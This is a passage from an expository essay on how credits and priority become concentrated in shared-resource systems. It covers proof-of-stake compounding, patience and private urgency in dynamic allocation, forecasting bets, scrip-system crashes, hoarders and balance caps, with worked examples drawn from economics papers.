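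How much the objection matters in practice depends on whether anyone would keep the growth rate constant. Fanti and colleagues suggest setting a new schedule at regular checkpoints, perhaps once a day. The table applies their variance formula to an agent that starts with half of 100 coins, as in Roşu and Saleh's simulations. All three schedules pay out 1,000 coins over the first 1,000 blocks.

| Reward schedule | Standard deviation after 1,000 blocks | Standard deviation after 10,000 blocks |
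|---|---|---|
| Constant reward of 1 coin | 0.047 | 0.050 |
| Geometric, with the same growth rate throughout | 0.038 | 0.118 |
| Geometric, recalculated every 1,000 blocks to pay out another 1,000 coins | 0.038 | 0.040 |

Continuing at the same growth rate is clearly the worst option in the long run, and it would multiply the number of coins by about 26 billion. With checkpoints and a steady total payout, the geometric schedule keeps its advantage over constant rewards, but the advantage is small here because the initial pool was already worth 100 constant rewards.

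*A Novel Approach to Alleviate Wealth Compounding in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies* (Naderi, Shariatpanahi and Bahrak, 2022) proposes paying half of each reward to the agent drawn and dividing the rest among all agents in proportion to their initial stakes. In simulations that started with a pool worth only half a reward, this reduced the standard deviation of the share held by an agent that started with one third from about 0.38 to 0.02. The rule pulls shares back towards their initial values, so it would also preserve any initial inequality. Someone who joined later would have no initial stake and so would receive nothing from the shared half.

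### Do the rich get richer?

Fanti and colleagues write that compounding leads to "a rich-get-richer effect, causing dramatic concentration of wealth". Roşu and Saleh quote this and argue that it is wrong, because on average a rich agent's share grows no more than a poor one's. In their model, investors who care only about expected returns also gain nothing by buying up coins to win more rewards, since the extra rewards only make up for the fall in each coin's value as new ones appear.

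Both papers prove that expected shares stay constant, and both find that a large initial pool reduces the spread of shares. Fanti and colleagues reject constant expected shares as a test of fairness because every reward schedule passes it, so they judge schedules by variance instead. Their main example has a pool worth a single reward, while Roşu and Saleh concentrate on pools that are large relative to the reward, where shares barely move.

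In the urn model, whoever wins early gets better odds afterwards, which can create large inequalities among agents who started out equal. These inequalities come from luck, since richer agents' shares are not expected to grow. There is little real-world evidence on how often this happens. Roşu and Saleh cite a study by Irresberger of three proof-of-stake currencies, in which concentration mostly stayed close to its starting level.

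All of this assumes that participants follow the rules. Fanti and colleagues also consider participants who secretly hold back blocks and release them later to cancel other people's. Such a participant wins more than its share of rewards, and compounding then improves its odds of winning more. The geometric schedule didn't prevent this in their simulations. The expected share of an agent that can cheat this way grows, like that of the richer agent with a biased coin.

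### Which credit systems fit these models

Most credit systems differ from the yard-sale model in two ways. Bidders choose what they stake, whereas agents in the yard-sale model can't refuse a bet. In the junction game, an agent that is running low can bid 0, wait its turn and collect the other agent's payment. Payments also go in the opposite direction, from the winner of a contest to the loser. If richer agents tend to bid more, credits flow from rich to poor, as they do when the loser of a toss gives up a fraction of its own wealth.

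A large balance helps a path-finding agent keep its route, but the agent pays credits each time it does. Its wealth would give it a lasting advantage only if keeping its route increased its balance.

The yard-sale model better fits markets in which agents trade credits for slots or other goods and sometimes misjudge the price. If the size of a typical mistake depends on the smaller of the two budgets, and mistakes are equally likely to favor either agent, the errors will compound as the coin tosses do. A designer could check whether these conditions hold from records of past trades.

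In the scrip system of Friedman and colleagues, every job costs exactly one credit. If agents accepted every job regardless of how many credits they had, each round would move one credit from a randomly chosen agent, if it had any, to another. Every such move is as likely as its reverse, so in the long run all possible divisions of the credits are equally likely. For 200 agents with an average of 10 credits, chance alone would produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.52, and the richest agent would hold about 3 percent of the credits on average. This inequality is considerable, but different agents would be richest at different times because a large balance doesn't improve an agent's odds of earning more.

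The urn model applies only if agents earn credits in proportion to their balances. In the main systems described so far, the credits an agent receives don't depend on its balance, whether they come from the junction game's pool, the food banks' daily redistribution or Google's administrators. But a designer could easily introduce compounding by paying interest on balances or by returning payments to agents in proportion to what they hold.

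Concentration can be worse in a closed credit system than in a blockchain. Suppose agents pay a tenth of all credits into a pool every round, and the pool returns them in proportion to balances at the start of the round. If every agent spends the same fraction of its balance, nobody's share changes. But an agent that spends nothing gains 10 percent per round, and its share more than doubles in eight rounds. Credits therefore go reliably to whoever is most willing to wait, whereas in the urn model everyone saves all their coins and only luck changes their shares.

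## Concentration through patience, skill and efficient trade

When balances earn interest, the agent most willing to wait gains on all the others. Even without interest, patience can have the same effect if agents are free to trade access now for access later. This doesn't depend on luck, and both sides want every trade.

### Patience

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and economist, conjectured in the 1920s that the most patient households would eventually own all of a society's capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, showed this for the steady state of a simple economy. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, used Ramsey's own version of the model to prove that in every equilibrium the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time, and that the outcome is efficient even though nobody can borrow.

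A two-agent example gives a sense of how quickly control concentrates. Each round, agents A and B divide one unit of a resource, such as a day of computing time, and they may trade claims on any future round. A share $x$ gives an agent utility $\ln x$, so doubling a share adds the same utility whatever its size. A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.95.

Let $p_t$ be the price, set at the start, of the resource in round $t$. An agent with discount factor $\beta_i$ chooses its shares $x_{i,t}$ to maximise $\sum_t \beta_i^t \ln x_{i,t}$ within its budget. Under the best plan, the last credit spent on each round adds the same utility $\lambda_i$, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving a credit from one round to another:

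$$\frac{\beta_i^t}{p_t\,x_{i,t}}=\lambda_i.$$

Dividing one agent's condition by the other's removes the price and leaves

$$\frac{x_{A,t}}{x_{B,t}}=\frac{x_{A,0}}{x_{B,0}}\left(\frac{0.99}{0.95}\right)^t.$$

The ratio of A's use to B's therefore grows by 4.2 percent per round. If they split the resource equally in round 0, A uses 7.9 times as much as B after 50 rounds, or 89 percent of the resource. After 100 rounds, A uses 61.8 times as much, or 98 percent.

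With logarithmic utility, an agent spends a fraction $1-\beta$ of its wealth each round, which is 1 percent for A and 5 percent for B. An equal split in round 0 therefore means that A started with five times B's wealth. If each agent instead starts out owning half of every round, A sells most of its early access to buy more later.

| Round | A's share if the agents split round 0 equally | A's share if the agents start with equal wealth |
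|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17% |
| 25 | 74% | 36% |
| 50 | 89% | 61% |
| 100 | 98% | 93% |

When A and B have equal wealth, B has the larger share in each of the first 40 rounds. In planning, B gives those rounds 87 percent of the total weight, while A gives 67 percent to later rounds. Both prefer this arrangement to splitting every round equally.

Few credit systems let an agent sell its next hundred rounds in advance. Agents in many systems can also keep getting credits after they run out, much as households in Ramsey's economy keep earning wages after their savings are gone. An impatient team at Google still receives its credit income, and a car with no credits can earn some by giving way. In such systems, savings would become concentrated among patient agents, who would be better able to win contested rounds at busy times, but the others would still have some access. The discussion of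 redistribution includes a simulation of the junction game with mixed patience.

A steady arrival of new agents may also limit concentration. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy where new agents keep arriving with no wealth. Depending on the conditions, its long-run equilibrium is either the one Ramsey described, in which only the most patient agents hold capital, or one in which less patient agents hold some too.

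### Private urgency

Access can also become concentrated even when agents are equally patient, because of what it takes to make them honest. The argument has four premises.

1. Only the agent knows how urgent its need is.
2. Without money, a system can reward an agent for admitting low urgency only by promising it more access later. An agent that claims high urgency has to accept less access later.
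3. What the system owes each agent therefore changes after every report, even if all agents are alike and honest.
4. Under the most efficient scheme, nothing reliably pulls these promises back to the middle.

If all four premises hold, promises to different agents grow more unequal until the inequality is extreme, or until some agents have permanent access and others have none. The first three premises apply to the junction game, where balances of 3, 15 and 9 credits after one encounter are promises of this kind. The fourth needs proof, and economists have proved versions of it under quite different assumptions.

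*Dynamic Allocation without Money* (Guo and Hörner, 2020) provides the clearest case for priority systems. In its model, a designer can supply one unit per round to a single agent. Each unit has a fixed cost, which can represent its value to somebody else. In one numerical example, the agent's discount factor is 0.95, a unit costs 0.5, and the agent values it at 0.6 in 60 percent of rounds and at 0.4 in the rest. The designer would like to supply the unit only when the agent values it at 0.6, but the agent always wants it.

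The designer tracks a promise, the average value per round that the agent can expect from now on. The agent gets an average value of 0.52 per round if it receives every unit, and 0.36 if it receives only the urgent ones. If the promise is currently 0.300, claiming the unit lowers it to 0.288 and passing raises it to 0.309. This difference is just large enough that an agent with the low value doesn't gain by lying.

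The promise grows like a debt that accrues interest at the agent's discount rate, and supplying the urgent units reduces it by 0.36 per round on average. It therefore tends to shrink when it is below 0.36, because the reduction exceeds the interest, and to grow when it is above 0.36. Once the promise is at or below 0.12, it falls whatever the agent reports, and the agent is certain to lose access.

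Guo and Hörner prove that, when the agent's values are independent from round to round, the promise under the best scheme converges with certainty to one of the two extremes. The agent ends up with every unit forever or with none. If $h$ and $l$ are the high and low values and $c$ is the cost, the odds are

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{never})}{\Pr(\text{always})}=\frac{(c-l)/l}{(h-c)/h}.$$

In the example, the agent has a 60 percent chance of losing access permanently and a 40 percent chance of getting it permanently. The formula for these odds includes neither the discount factor nor the frequency of urgent rounds, though both affect how quickly the promise moves.

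The same scheme can run on something like credits. The agent is entitled to claim a number of units in a row without giving a reason, and whenever it declines a unit, the designer adds more to the end of the entitlement. Eventually the entitlement is either zero or infinite. When urgency tends to last from one round to the next, the designer has to add more for each unit the agent declines, so the entitlement reaches zero or infinity sooner.

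### What the other theorems prove

In Guo and Hörner's model, nobody else competes for the resource. Atkeson and Lucas's model in *On Efficient Distribution With Private Information* (1992) is closer to a credit system, because a large population divides a fixed supply every period. Each person's need varies and is known only to them, and each extra unit is worth less to them than the one before. For several utility functions, Atkeson and Lucas find that efficiency requires inequality to grow continually, with a shrinking fraction of people receiving a growing fraction of the resource. Economists call this result immiseration. The paper shows it only for those functions, not for every efficient allocation.

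*Income Fluctuations and Asymmetric Information* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) presents a theorem about an agent who dislikes risk, has a fluctuating private income and can deal with only one banker. *Credit Market Conditions for Mass Enrichment or Impoverishment* (Myerson, 2025) restates and proves the theorem in a simpler form. In Myerson's numerical example, the agent's income is 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under the best contract, an agent with no income receives 0.965 for immediate use and gives up future resources worth 0.672. An agent with an income of 2 pays 0.945 and receives future resources worth 0.650. The agent therefore loses future resources worth an average of 0.011 per period.

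Wealth drifts down because the same difference in future wealth matters more to a poor agent than to a rich one, so it is cheaper to deter a poor agent from lying. The proof is short. Let $V'(r_t)$ be the value to the agent of a little more wealth when it has resources $r_t$. Under the best contract,

$$\frac{1}{V'(r_t)}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{V'(r_{t+1})}\right].$$

A quantity that is never negative and has no expected change must eventually settle at some value. That value can't be positive, because each period's income moves the agent's wealth again, so the quantity must fall to zero. This means a little more wealth becomes enormously valuable and the agent's resources fall without limit. Thomas and Worrall prove that this happens with probability 1.

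The result most directly about control is in *From Equals to Despots*, a preliminary draft by Carrasco and Fuchs. A small group must repeatedly agree on one action, as the members of a monetary union do when they set an interest rate. Each member's favorite action changes from period to period, and only that member knows it. Members with unusual preferences are tempted to exaggerate them to sway the decision. Under the best scheme, a member who reports an extreme preference has more influence now and less later. Carrasco and Fuchs prove that one member eventually becomes a permanent dictator, although all started out equal. The dictatorship lasts because a dictator has no reason to misreport, so the scheme has no further reason to shift influence.

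The paper compares this with Casella's voting system, in which each member receives one vote per period and can save votes for later. A member with strong preferences several periods in a row can fall far behind the others in votes, but keeps receiving new ones. The best scheme also lets members borrow against future votes, and eventually one member has none left to borrow against.

All these theorems concern the best possible scheme, and most assume a designer who can commit to it forever. None covers the junction game, whose equilibrium has a stable distribution of balances. In a simple credit system, regular income or a share of the pool can prevent the permanent exclusion that the optimal schemes produce, though this usually reduces efficiency.

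In Myerson's example, an agent's fortunes depend mainly on luck for a long time. Wealth moves up or down by about 0.66 each period, sixty times the average loss, so the accumulated loss takes about 3,600 periods to match the typical size of the random swings. Hemsley likewise notes in *Short-run immiseration in repeated moral hazard* that the pattern is less clear in the short run, when good outcomes can push an agent's prospects up.

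### Alternatives to extreme inequality

A designer could accept a slightly worse scheme to avoid dictatorship. Carrasco and Fuchs show that their scheme, which ends in dictatorship, comes arbitrarily close to full efficiency as agents become more patient. They also describe a budget scheme by Jackson and Sonnenschein that does the same when agents are patient and there are enough rounds. The budget scheme limits how often each agent may report each level of need, so nobody can accumulate extra influence. When agents are very patient, a scheme that ends in dictatorship therefore has little advantage.

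The gain can be large when urgency persists. Guo and Hörner give a two-round example in which the agent's value is 3 or 1 with equal probability and a unit costs 2.25. If the second value is independent of the first, a fixed quota of one unit achieves 80 percent of the net benefit of the best scheme. If the value has a 70 percent chance of staying the same, the quota achieves only 29 percent.

Fairness sometimes requires no loss of efficiency. Olszewski and Safronov (2020), in *Efficient dynamic allocations in endowment economies with linear utilities and private information*, change Atkeson and Lucas's model so that each extra unit is worth as much to a person as the one before. For some parameters, the only efficient allocation still leads to immiseration. For others, the whole supply can go to people with urgent needs in every period, and some efficient allocations then guarantee everyone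 a minimum of future utility at all times.

To build such an allocation, the planner stops supplying anyone whose promise falls below a cutoff. Other people with urgent needs receive that person's share until the promise recovers. No value is lost, because a unit is worth the same to everyone whose need is urgent. This requires people to care enough about the future to give way when their need is not urgent. If urgent and ordinary needs are equally likely and an urgent one is worth twice as much, the model requires a discount factor of only one third.

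The junction game resembles Olszewski and Safronov's model in that going first is worth the same to a car each time it is in a hurry. However, a person in their model can use any amount in one period, so the planner can honor even a huge promise entirely in urgent periods, whereas a car can go first only once per encounter. Guo and Hörner's agent is also limited to one unit per round, so a large enough promise forces the designer to supply units that aren't urgent. Chip time at Google may be closer to Olszewski and Safronov's model, at least for teams that can use many chips at once.

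Olszewski and Safronov find cases in which a planner can guarantee everyone a minimum without losing efficiency, but a market can't. In a market where everyone pays the same price, if one person with an urgent need strictly prefers to spend now, all others with urgent needs do too, and they spend everything they have. A planner can do better in these cases because it can limit what a particular person uses, depending on that person's history. Olszewski and Safronov also show that a minimum is always possible if the group can borrow from and lend to outsiders at an interest rate that exactly offsets its impatience.

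The designer can also impose a minimum directly. Atkeson and Lucas (1993), in *Efficiency and Equality in a Simple Model of Unemployment Insurance*, require that no worker's expected future utility fall below a fixed level. Under the most efficient scheme that meets this requirement, the distribution of promises stabilizes instead of spreading out forever. The minimum limits the incentives a designer can offer, because a worker already at the minimum cannot be penalized further.

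Farhi and Werning (2007), in *Inequality and Social Discounting*, change the planner's goal instead. In their model, each "agent" is a family whose living members care about their descendants, but less than about themselves. If the planner considers only the first generation's welfare, immiseration is efficient, because that generation gains from better insurance and cares little about what happens centuries later. Farhi and Werning also give later generations some direct weight, which makes the planner more patient than the families. However small the difference in patience, promises then tend to return towards the average, and nobody remains trapped at the bottom. Their working paper *Inequality, Social Discounting and Estate Taxation* shows that income taxes combined with a progressive estate tax can achieve this. The closest equivalent in a credit system would be a charge on balances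 carried into a new period, at a rate that rises with the balance.

### Skill at forecasting

Agents may also disagree about the future and bet on it. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study economies in which people hold different beliefs. They prove that in any allocation where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, only discount factors and beliefs determine who keeps a share in the long run. Risk aversion makes no difference. Among equally patient people, those who learn from experience and initially considered the truth possible have the advantage.

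The earlier calculation also works with beliefs. Suppose labs A and B share a computing cluster that has high capacity on 60 percent of days, at random. A knows this, whereas B thinks the odds are even. They are equally patient, have logarithmic utility and can trade access that depends on each day's capacity. A buys more access in case capacity is high, and B buys more in case it is low. After each day's outcome $o$, the ratio of A's share to B's changes by the factor

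$$\frac{\beta_A}{\beta_B}\cdot\frac{P_A(o)}{P_B(o)},$$

where $P_A(o)$ and $P_B(o)$ are the probabilities that the two labs gave that outcome. The ratio rises by 20 percent after a high-capacity day and falls by 20 percent after a low-capacity day. If the labs start with equal shares and 60 of the first 100 days have high capacity, A ends up with 88 percent of the access. After another 100 such days, it has 98 percent.

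Patience can cancel out this advantage. If B's discount factor is 0.99 and A's is 0.97, B's greater patience almost exactly offsets A's better forecasting. If A is any less patient than that, B gradually takes over.

Blume and Easley's result requires complete markets, in which agents can trade access that depends on any event they disagree about. They show that it can fail when some of these trades are impossible. Most credit systems sell access only for the current round, so the result doesn't guarantee that a good forecaster will drive the others out, though it can still save credits for days when it expects low prices.

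Driving them out would also waste information. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* points out that if a market leaves only the most accurate agent, it loses the accuracy that comes from averaging opposite errors. If one lab expects 50 requests tomorrow, another expects 70, and the true number is 58, the labs are off by 8 and 12, but their average of 60 is off by only 2.

### One machine with two owners

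Beliefs can also shift control inside a single decision-maker. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two countries, that jointly build a machine to act for them and agree on its policy in advance. The parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch proves that under any Pareto-optimal policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for the other, the machine must evaluate each party's interests using that party's own beliefs. It must also shift priority over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

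*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a cake. A robot will give it to Alice, give it to Bob or cut it in half for them to share. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the color. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects $0.9\times 30=27$.

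A Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, each calculated with that party's own probabilities. Suppose the initial weights are equal. When the robot sees a red cake, each weight is multiplied by the probability that party had given to red, so their ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores $0.9\times 30=27$, and cutting it in half scores $0.9\times 20+0.1\times 20=20$. The robot cuts a cake in half only if neither party's weight is more than twice the other's.

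The new weights also apply to later decisions. If a second cake arrives and everyone agrees on its color, Alice still gets all of it. Bob can recover, for example if he later predicts an observation correctly at nine-to-one odds against Alice, but being right about things the machine never observes doesn't help him. Critch and Russell show that if a machine instead keeps the weights fixed and recalculates expected utilities after seeing the cake, one party always expects to do worse than under the bet.

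This result doesn't require credits. The weights work like balances, and each observation moves some priority from the worse predictor to the better one. A long series of observations can leave one party with almost all the control.

### Did the losers really agree?

In all of these models, the agents who end up with little access agreed to the arrangement, and many would do so again. It is hard to say that B was wronged in the patience example, since it got most of the resource in the rounds it cared about most. B would have a stronger complaint if it were a lab whose director sold the next decade's microscope time and then retired, because the lab's later members didn't agree to the sale and got nothing from it. Farhi and Werning's weights on future generations address this problem.

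It also matters why B was impatient. Someone with a second route to work can wait for a day when access is cheap, while someone with only one route may have to buy access at any price. This would look like a difference in patience, but the result would reflect unequal alternatives.

When urgency is private, the agents who lose access mostly had urgent needs early on. They accepted that risk in exchange for better service at the start. The outcome eventually becomes wasteful, however. Guo and Hörner's agent may be shut out even when its need is urgent, or receive units it values at less than their cost. Once it is shut out, both it and the designer could gain from starting again. But an agent that expects a restart has less to fear from losing access, so a designer who plans one must accept less honest reports from the beginning.

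Agreement counts for less when it rests on contradictory beliefs. Alice and Bob each expect to get 27 from their bet, but together they get only 30, compared with 40 if they cut the cake in half. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average instead of 20. At least one of them is mistaken, and an adviser could recommend against the bet without knowing which. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to compare markets when people trade on different beliefs, and describes circumstances in which restricting trade is an improvement.

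Beliefs about the resource itself are a harder case. If one lab is consistently better at predicting when the cluster will fail, giving it more say over maintenance could help everyone, but its better predictions don't justify giving it priority in unrelated disputes.

Myerson shows that even fully informed consent may not settle the question. His agent can either deal with one banker under the contract described earlier or borrow and save with many competing bankers. Under competition, the agent's wealth grows without limit in the long run with probability 1, whereas under the single banker's contract it shrinks with probability 1. The agent still prefers the single banker at the outset, because that contract gives better protection against bad periods. In his example, that contract is worth as much as a certain income of 0.990 per period, compared with 0.975 under competition and 0.760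 without credit.

An agent that is free to give up its access to other bankers will therefore do so, even though it knows it will almost surely end up poor. Myerson concludes that a society that values having many free and prosperous citizens must make the right to use competing bankers inalienable, so that agents can't sign it away. He mentions Solon's law in ancient Athens, which prohibited citizens from offering themselves as collateral for loans. In his example, making the right inalienable costs the agent the equivalent of about 1.5 percent of its average income.

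The argument also applies to priority if people outside the trade have a stake in how widely access is spread. A lab that sells all its future microscope time harms mainly itself if four others remain to compete with the buyer. But if it is the last independent lab, the sale lets the buyer shut out newcomers who had no say in the sale.

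## Caps on balances

A cap limits how many credits an agent may hold, unlike making a right inalienable, which limits what an agent may sell. Agents that earn credits by working usually choose to stop earning once they reach some balance.

### When agents stop earning

*Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) studies scrip systems of the kind described earlier, where every job costs one credit. An agent with few credits wants to work, because a run of requests could leave it unable to pay. An agent with plenty would rather wait, since the work is a burden now and it won't need the extra credit for a long time. Each agent therefore uses a threshold strategy, volunteering only when its balance is below some number $k$. The companion paper, *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, shows that equilibria exist in which every agent does this.

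Suppose a job costs the worker $a$ and is worth $v$ to the agent that requests it. A credit earned at the top of the range is the last one the agent will spend. If $J$ is the number of rounds an agent with $k$ credits takes to run out, and $\delta$ is its discount factor, the threshold is the largest $k$ for which

$$a\le v\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^{J}].$$

In one of the paper's examples, a job costs 0.08 to the agent doing it and is worth 1 to the agent requesting it, and agents discount the future by 3 percent over the average time between their requests. If an agent can earn credits as often as it spends them, the formula gives a threshold of 18. At a discount of 0.3 percent, the threshold is 58, so even very patient agents eventually stop earning more credits.

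These limits make balances more equal. When agents in the earlier scrip example accepted every job, chance alone produced a Gini coefficient of about 0.52 at an average of 10 credits. If every agent stops accepting jobs at 20 credits, all balances from 0 to 20 are equally common in a large population, and the coefficient is 0.35. The fraction of agents with no credits also falls, from 9 percent to 5 percent, so fewer requests fail for lack of credits.

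### Credit supply and monetary crashes

In a large scrip system, somebody is nearly always able and willing to do a job. Welfare therefore depends mainly on how many agents have no credits, and a designer can reduce that number by issuing more credits. With a threshold of 20 credits, about 15 percent of agents have none when the average balance is 5, 5 percent when it is 10, and 0.6 percent when it is 15.

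But agents lower their thresholds as credits become easier to get. Kash and colleagues prove that welfare rises with the supply of credits up to a critical point. Beyond that point there is what they call a monetary crash, where nobody works in any equilibrium with threshold strategies. In the example with a job cost of 0.08, the crash happens when the average supply is between 10.25 and 10.5 credits per agent, well below the 18 that an agent might want to hold.

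Suppose two agents share 12 credits and each works only when it has fewer than 10. Neither balance can fall below 2, so each agent holds 2 credits it will never need, and both would do better to stop working at 8. Then neither balance can fall below 4, so they lower their thresholds to 4. Neither agent is ever below that threshold, so nobody works. In a large population, agents can run out of credits, but they rarely do, and they reason in the same way.

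About 150 couples in the Capitol Hill Babysitting Co-op in Washington, D.C., paid each other in coupons, each good for half an hour of babysitting. At first there were too few coupons, so couples stayed at home to save them, which left others with no chance to earn any. Requiring members to go out more often didn't work, so the co-op issued more coupons. Trade recovered, but the co-op kept adding coupons until most couples felt rich and hardly anyone would babysit.

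A designer can avoid a crash by keeping the supply somewhat below the critical point. Changing the price has the same effect as changing the supply, since doubling the price of a job halves what every balance can buy. Kash and colleagues suggest lowering the price as the group grows and letting new agents join with no credits, so nobody has a reason to leave and rejoin for a fresh allowance. They expect freely moving prices to rise with the supply and prevent a crash, but at the risk of speculation and booms.

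Agents who work for nothing, whom Kash and colleagues call altruists, have the same effect as extra credits. A few of them help everyone, but in one calculation about 1,150 altruists who can each handle 1 percent of jobs are enough to make all other agents stop working.

### Hoarders

A hoarder earns credits whenever it can and rarely spends them. Rankings can encourage hoarding. SETI@home, a project that borrowed volunteers' computers to analyze radio signals, ranked its contributors by how much work they returned, and some submitted fake results to climb the list.

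Kash and colleagues model hoarders as agents who volunteer for every job, whatever their balance. They prove that when the supply of credits is fixed, adding hoarders never raises welfare and may lower it, because fewer credits circulate among the other agents. In the same example, with an average of 9 credits per agent, their formula for the distribution of balances implies that about 5 percent of agents have none. If a tenth of the agents become hoarders who still pay for their own requests, the hoarders collect about a fifth of all credits, and the share of other agents with none rises to about 8 percent.

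Hoarders also make a crash less likely, because they will always work for a credit, so the designer can issue more credits. Doubling the average to 18 credits would cause a crash in a population without hoarders, but with them it reduces the fraction of ordinary agents who have no credits to about 6 percent. Taken literally, the model implies that the supply should be infinite, but Kash and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep hoarding credits that were so easy to get.

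Adding credits restores service but makes holdings much more concentrated. After the doubling, the hoarders hold more than half of all credits. This gives them little control in a scrip system, since the price is fixed and they can't outbid anyone, but in a system with auctions they could use the same balances to shut others out.

A hoarder that never spends is a bigger problem, because it would eventually absorb any fixed supply of credits. An imposed cap limits this loss. If 100 of 1,000 agents are hoarders and no agent may hold more than 40 credits, the hoarders can remove at most 4,000 from circulation, and the designer can issue replacements. The designer would then have to watch for hoarders that start spending, since 4,000 extra credits returning to circulation could cause a crash.

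### What a designer can cap

The most obvious safeguard is to cap each agent's balance. If no agent may hold more than $C$ credits and the average is $m$, at least a fraction $m/C$ of the agents must hold credits, and the Gini coefficient can't exceed $1-m/C$. For example, if 200 agents hold an average of 10 credits and the cap is 40, at least 50 agents must hold credits and the Gini coefficient is at most 0.75.

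A cap on balances doesn't limit the credits that pass through an account. If the pool in the microscope example gives lab A 60 percent of every payment, A can keep taking about 60 percent of the rounds without holding many credits.

A cap on bids limits what an agent can spend on one round. Google's system ties this cap to each team's income. A cap is most useful when needs are predictable. When everyone knew which 100 rounds lab B needed, lab A could bid 6 in each, and B could win at most 16. With bids capped at 2 and ties settled by coin toss, B can bid 2 every time and win about 48, assuming the other labs stay out. However, nobody can then signal a need worth more than 2 credits.

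The designer can also cap the share of the resource that an agent receives, for example at 300 of 1,000 microscope rounds. This limits control directly, regardless of balances. If the cap counts rounds that nobody else wants, the microscope may sit idle. If it counts only contested rounds, rivals can use up A's allowance by placing very small bids. An agent can also evade any of these limits by opening several accounts. The discussion of split identities covers this problem, along with legal limits on holdings.

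### Credits above the cap

A cap on balances needs a rule for payments that would push an agent over it. *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (Censi, Bolognani and colleagues, 2019) studies an early version of the junction game in which the winner keeps any credits the loser has no room for. The table compares this rule with two alternatives when the cap is 12, the winner has 8 credits and bids 6, and the loser has 9.

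| Rule for the overflow | Winner's new balance | Loser's new balance | Credits leaving both accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner keeps it | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| System destroys it | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| System puts it in a common pool | 2 | 12 | 3 |

If the winner keeps the overflow, the total supply stays constant, but two agents at the cap can meet repeatedly without any credits changing hands. Destroying the overflow shrinks the supply, so the designer must issue new credits from time to time. Sending the overflow to a pool avoids both problems and spreads credits to agents who may need them more.

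None of these rules rewards an agent at the cap for giving way, so it might as well bid even when its trip is barely urgent. A car with a truly urgent trip may then have to wait.

Censi and colleagues computed equilibria for their capped game and found that social welfare came very close to what a central planner could achieve. In their model, however, a car that isn't in a hurry loses nothing by giving way, even when its balance is at the cap. The later model by Elokda and colleagues has no cap.

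### The cost of a cap for two agents

In the simplest case, two agents, A and B, trade favors. Each round, one of them needs a favor, with equal probability, and the other can always provide it. A favor costs one credit, and there are $C$ credits in total. If A has all $C$ credits, B can't pay, so no trade happens in rounds when B needs help.

Let $\pi(x)$ be the long-run fraction of rounds in which A has $x$ credits. A's balance rises from $x$ to $x+1$ when B needs a favor and falls back when A needs one, each with probability one half. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so

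$$\tfrac12\pi(x)=\tfrac12\pi(x+1).$$

All $C+1$ possible balances are therefore equally common. A trade falls through if A needs a favor and has no credits, or if B needs one and A has all of them. The fraction of lost trades is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{C+1}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{C+1}=\frac{1}{C+1}.$$

Kash and colleagues find that an agent in a large scrip system gets $k/(k+1)$ of its requests if it has a threshold of $k$ and can earn as often as it spends. A cap of $C$ on balances gives the same result, so the agent misses 20 percent of its requests for $C=4$ and 4 percent for $C=24$.

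In a large group, a cap can reduce the number of failed requests. When one agent reaches the cap, another agent does the next job and receives the credit. If the average balance is half the cap $C$, a fraction $1/(C+1)$ of agents have no credits. If the designer removed the cap without changing the supply of credits, and agents accepted every job, the fraction would be $2/(C+2)$, nearly twice as high.

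When needs are unequal, adding credits reduces failed trades only up to a point. If A needs the favor in 60 percent of rounds and B in 40 percent, raising the supply from 4 credits to 24 lowers the share of trades that fail from 26 percent to 20 percent. No supply can bring it lower, because A can't receive more favors than it gives. Almost all the extra credits end up with B, who needs them less.

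### How many favors an agent will do

So far, both agents have helped whenever the other had enough credits. Economists use chip mechanisms, in which chips serve as credits, to study whether agents would want to do this. Abdulkadiroğlu and Bagwell (2013), in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Favors in Cooperative Relationships*, associate the approach with a 2001 paper by Möbius. In their own model, one of two players may receive income in each period, and the income is worth more on average if that player invests it in the other. Only the recipient can see that income arrived. Under a chip mechanism, both players start with the same number of chips. A player who receives income sends all of it to the other in exchange for a chip, or sends nothing if the other has no chips left.

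A player can always pretend to have no income, so its only reason to help is to earn another chip. Another chip is worth less to a player as its balance grows, which limits how many chips the players can use.

We can find the limit for the two-agent game. Let $D(x)$ be the value to an agent of having $x$ credits instead of $x-1$. The agent is equally likely to spend or earn a credit next, so

$$D(x)=\frac{\delta}{2}\bigl[D(x-1)+D(x+1)\bigr].$$

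At the bottom of the range, an extra credit buys a favor worth $v$ that the agent would otherwise miss. At the top, it spares the agent a favor that would cost $a$. These two facts give the boundary values $D(0)=v/\delta$ and $D(C+1)=a/\delta$. An agent one credit short of the maximum will help if $\delta D(C)\ge a$, which works out to

$$\frac{v}{a}\ge\frac{\cosh\left(\theta\left(C+\frac12\right)\right)}{\cosh(\theta/2)},\qquad \cosh\theta=\frac1\delta.$$

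The table shows the largest $C$ that satisfies this condition, along with the fraction of trades that still fall through.

| Discount factor per round | A favor costs half of what it is worth | A favor costs a fifth of what it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $C=2$, 33% lost | $C=4$, 20% lost |
| 0.99 | $C=8$, 11% lost | $C=15$, 6% lost |
| 0.999 | $C=28$, 3% lost | $C=50$, 2% lost |

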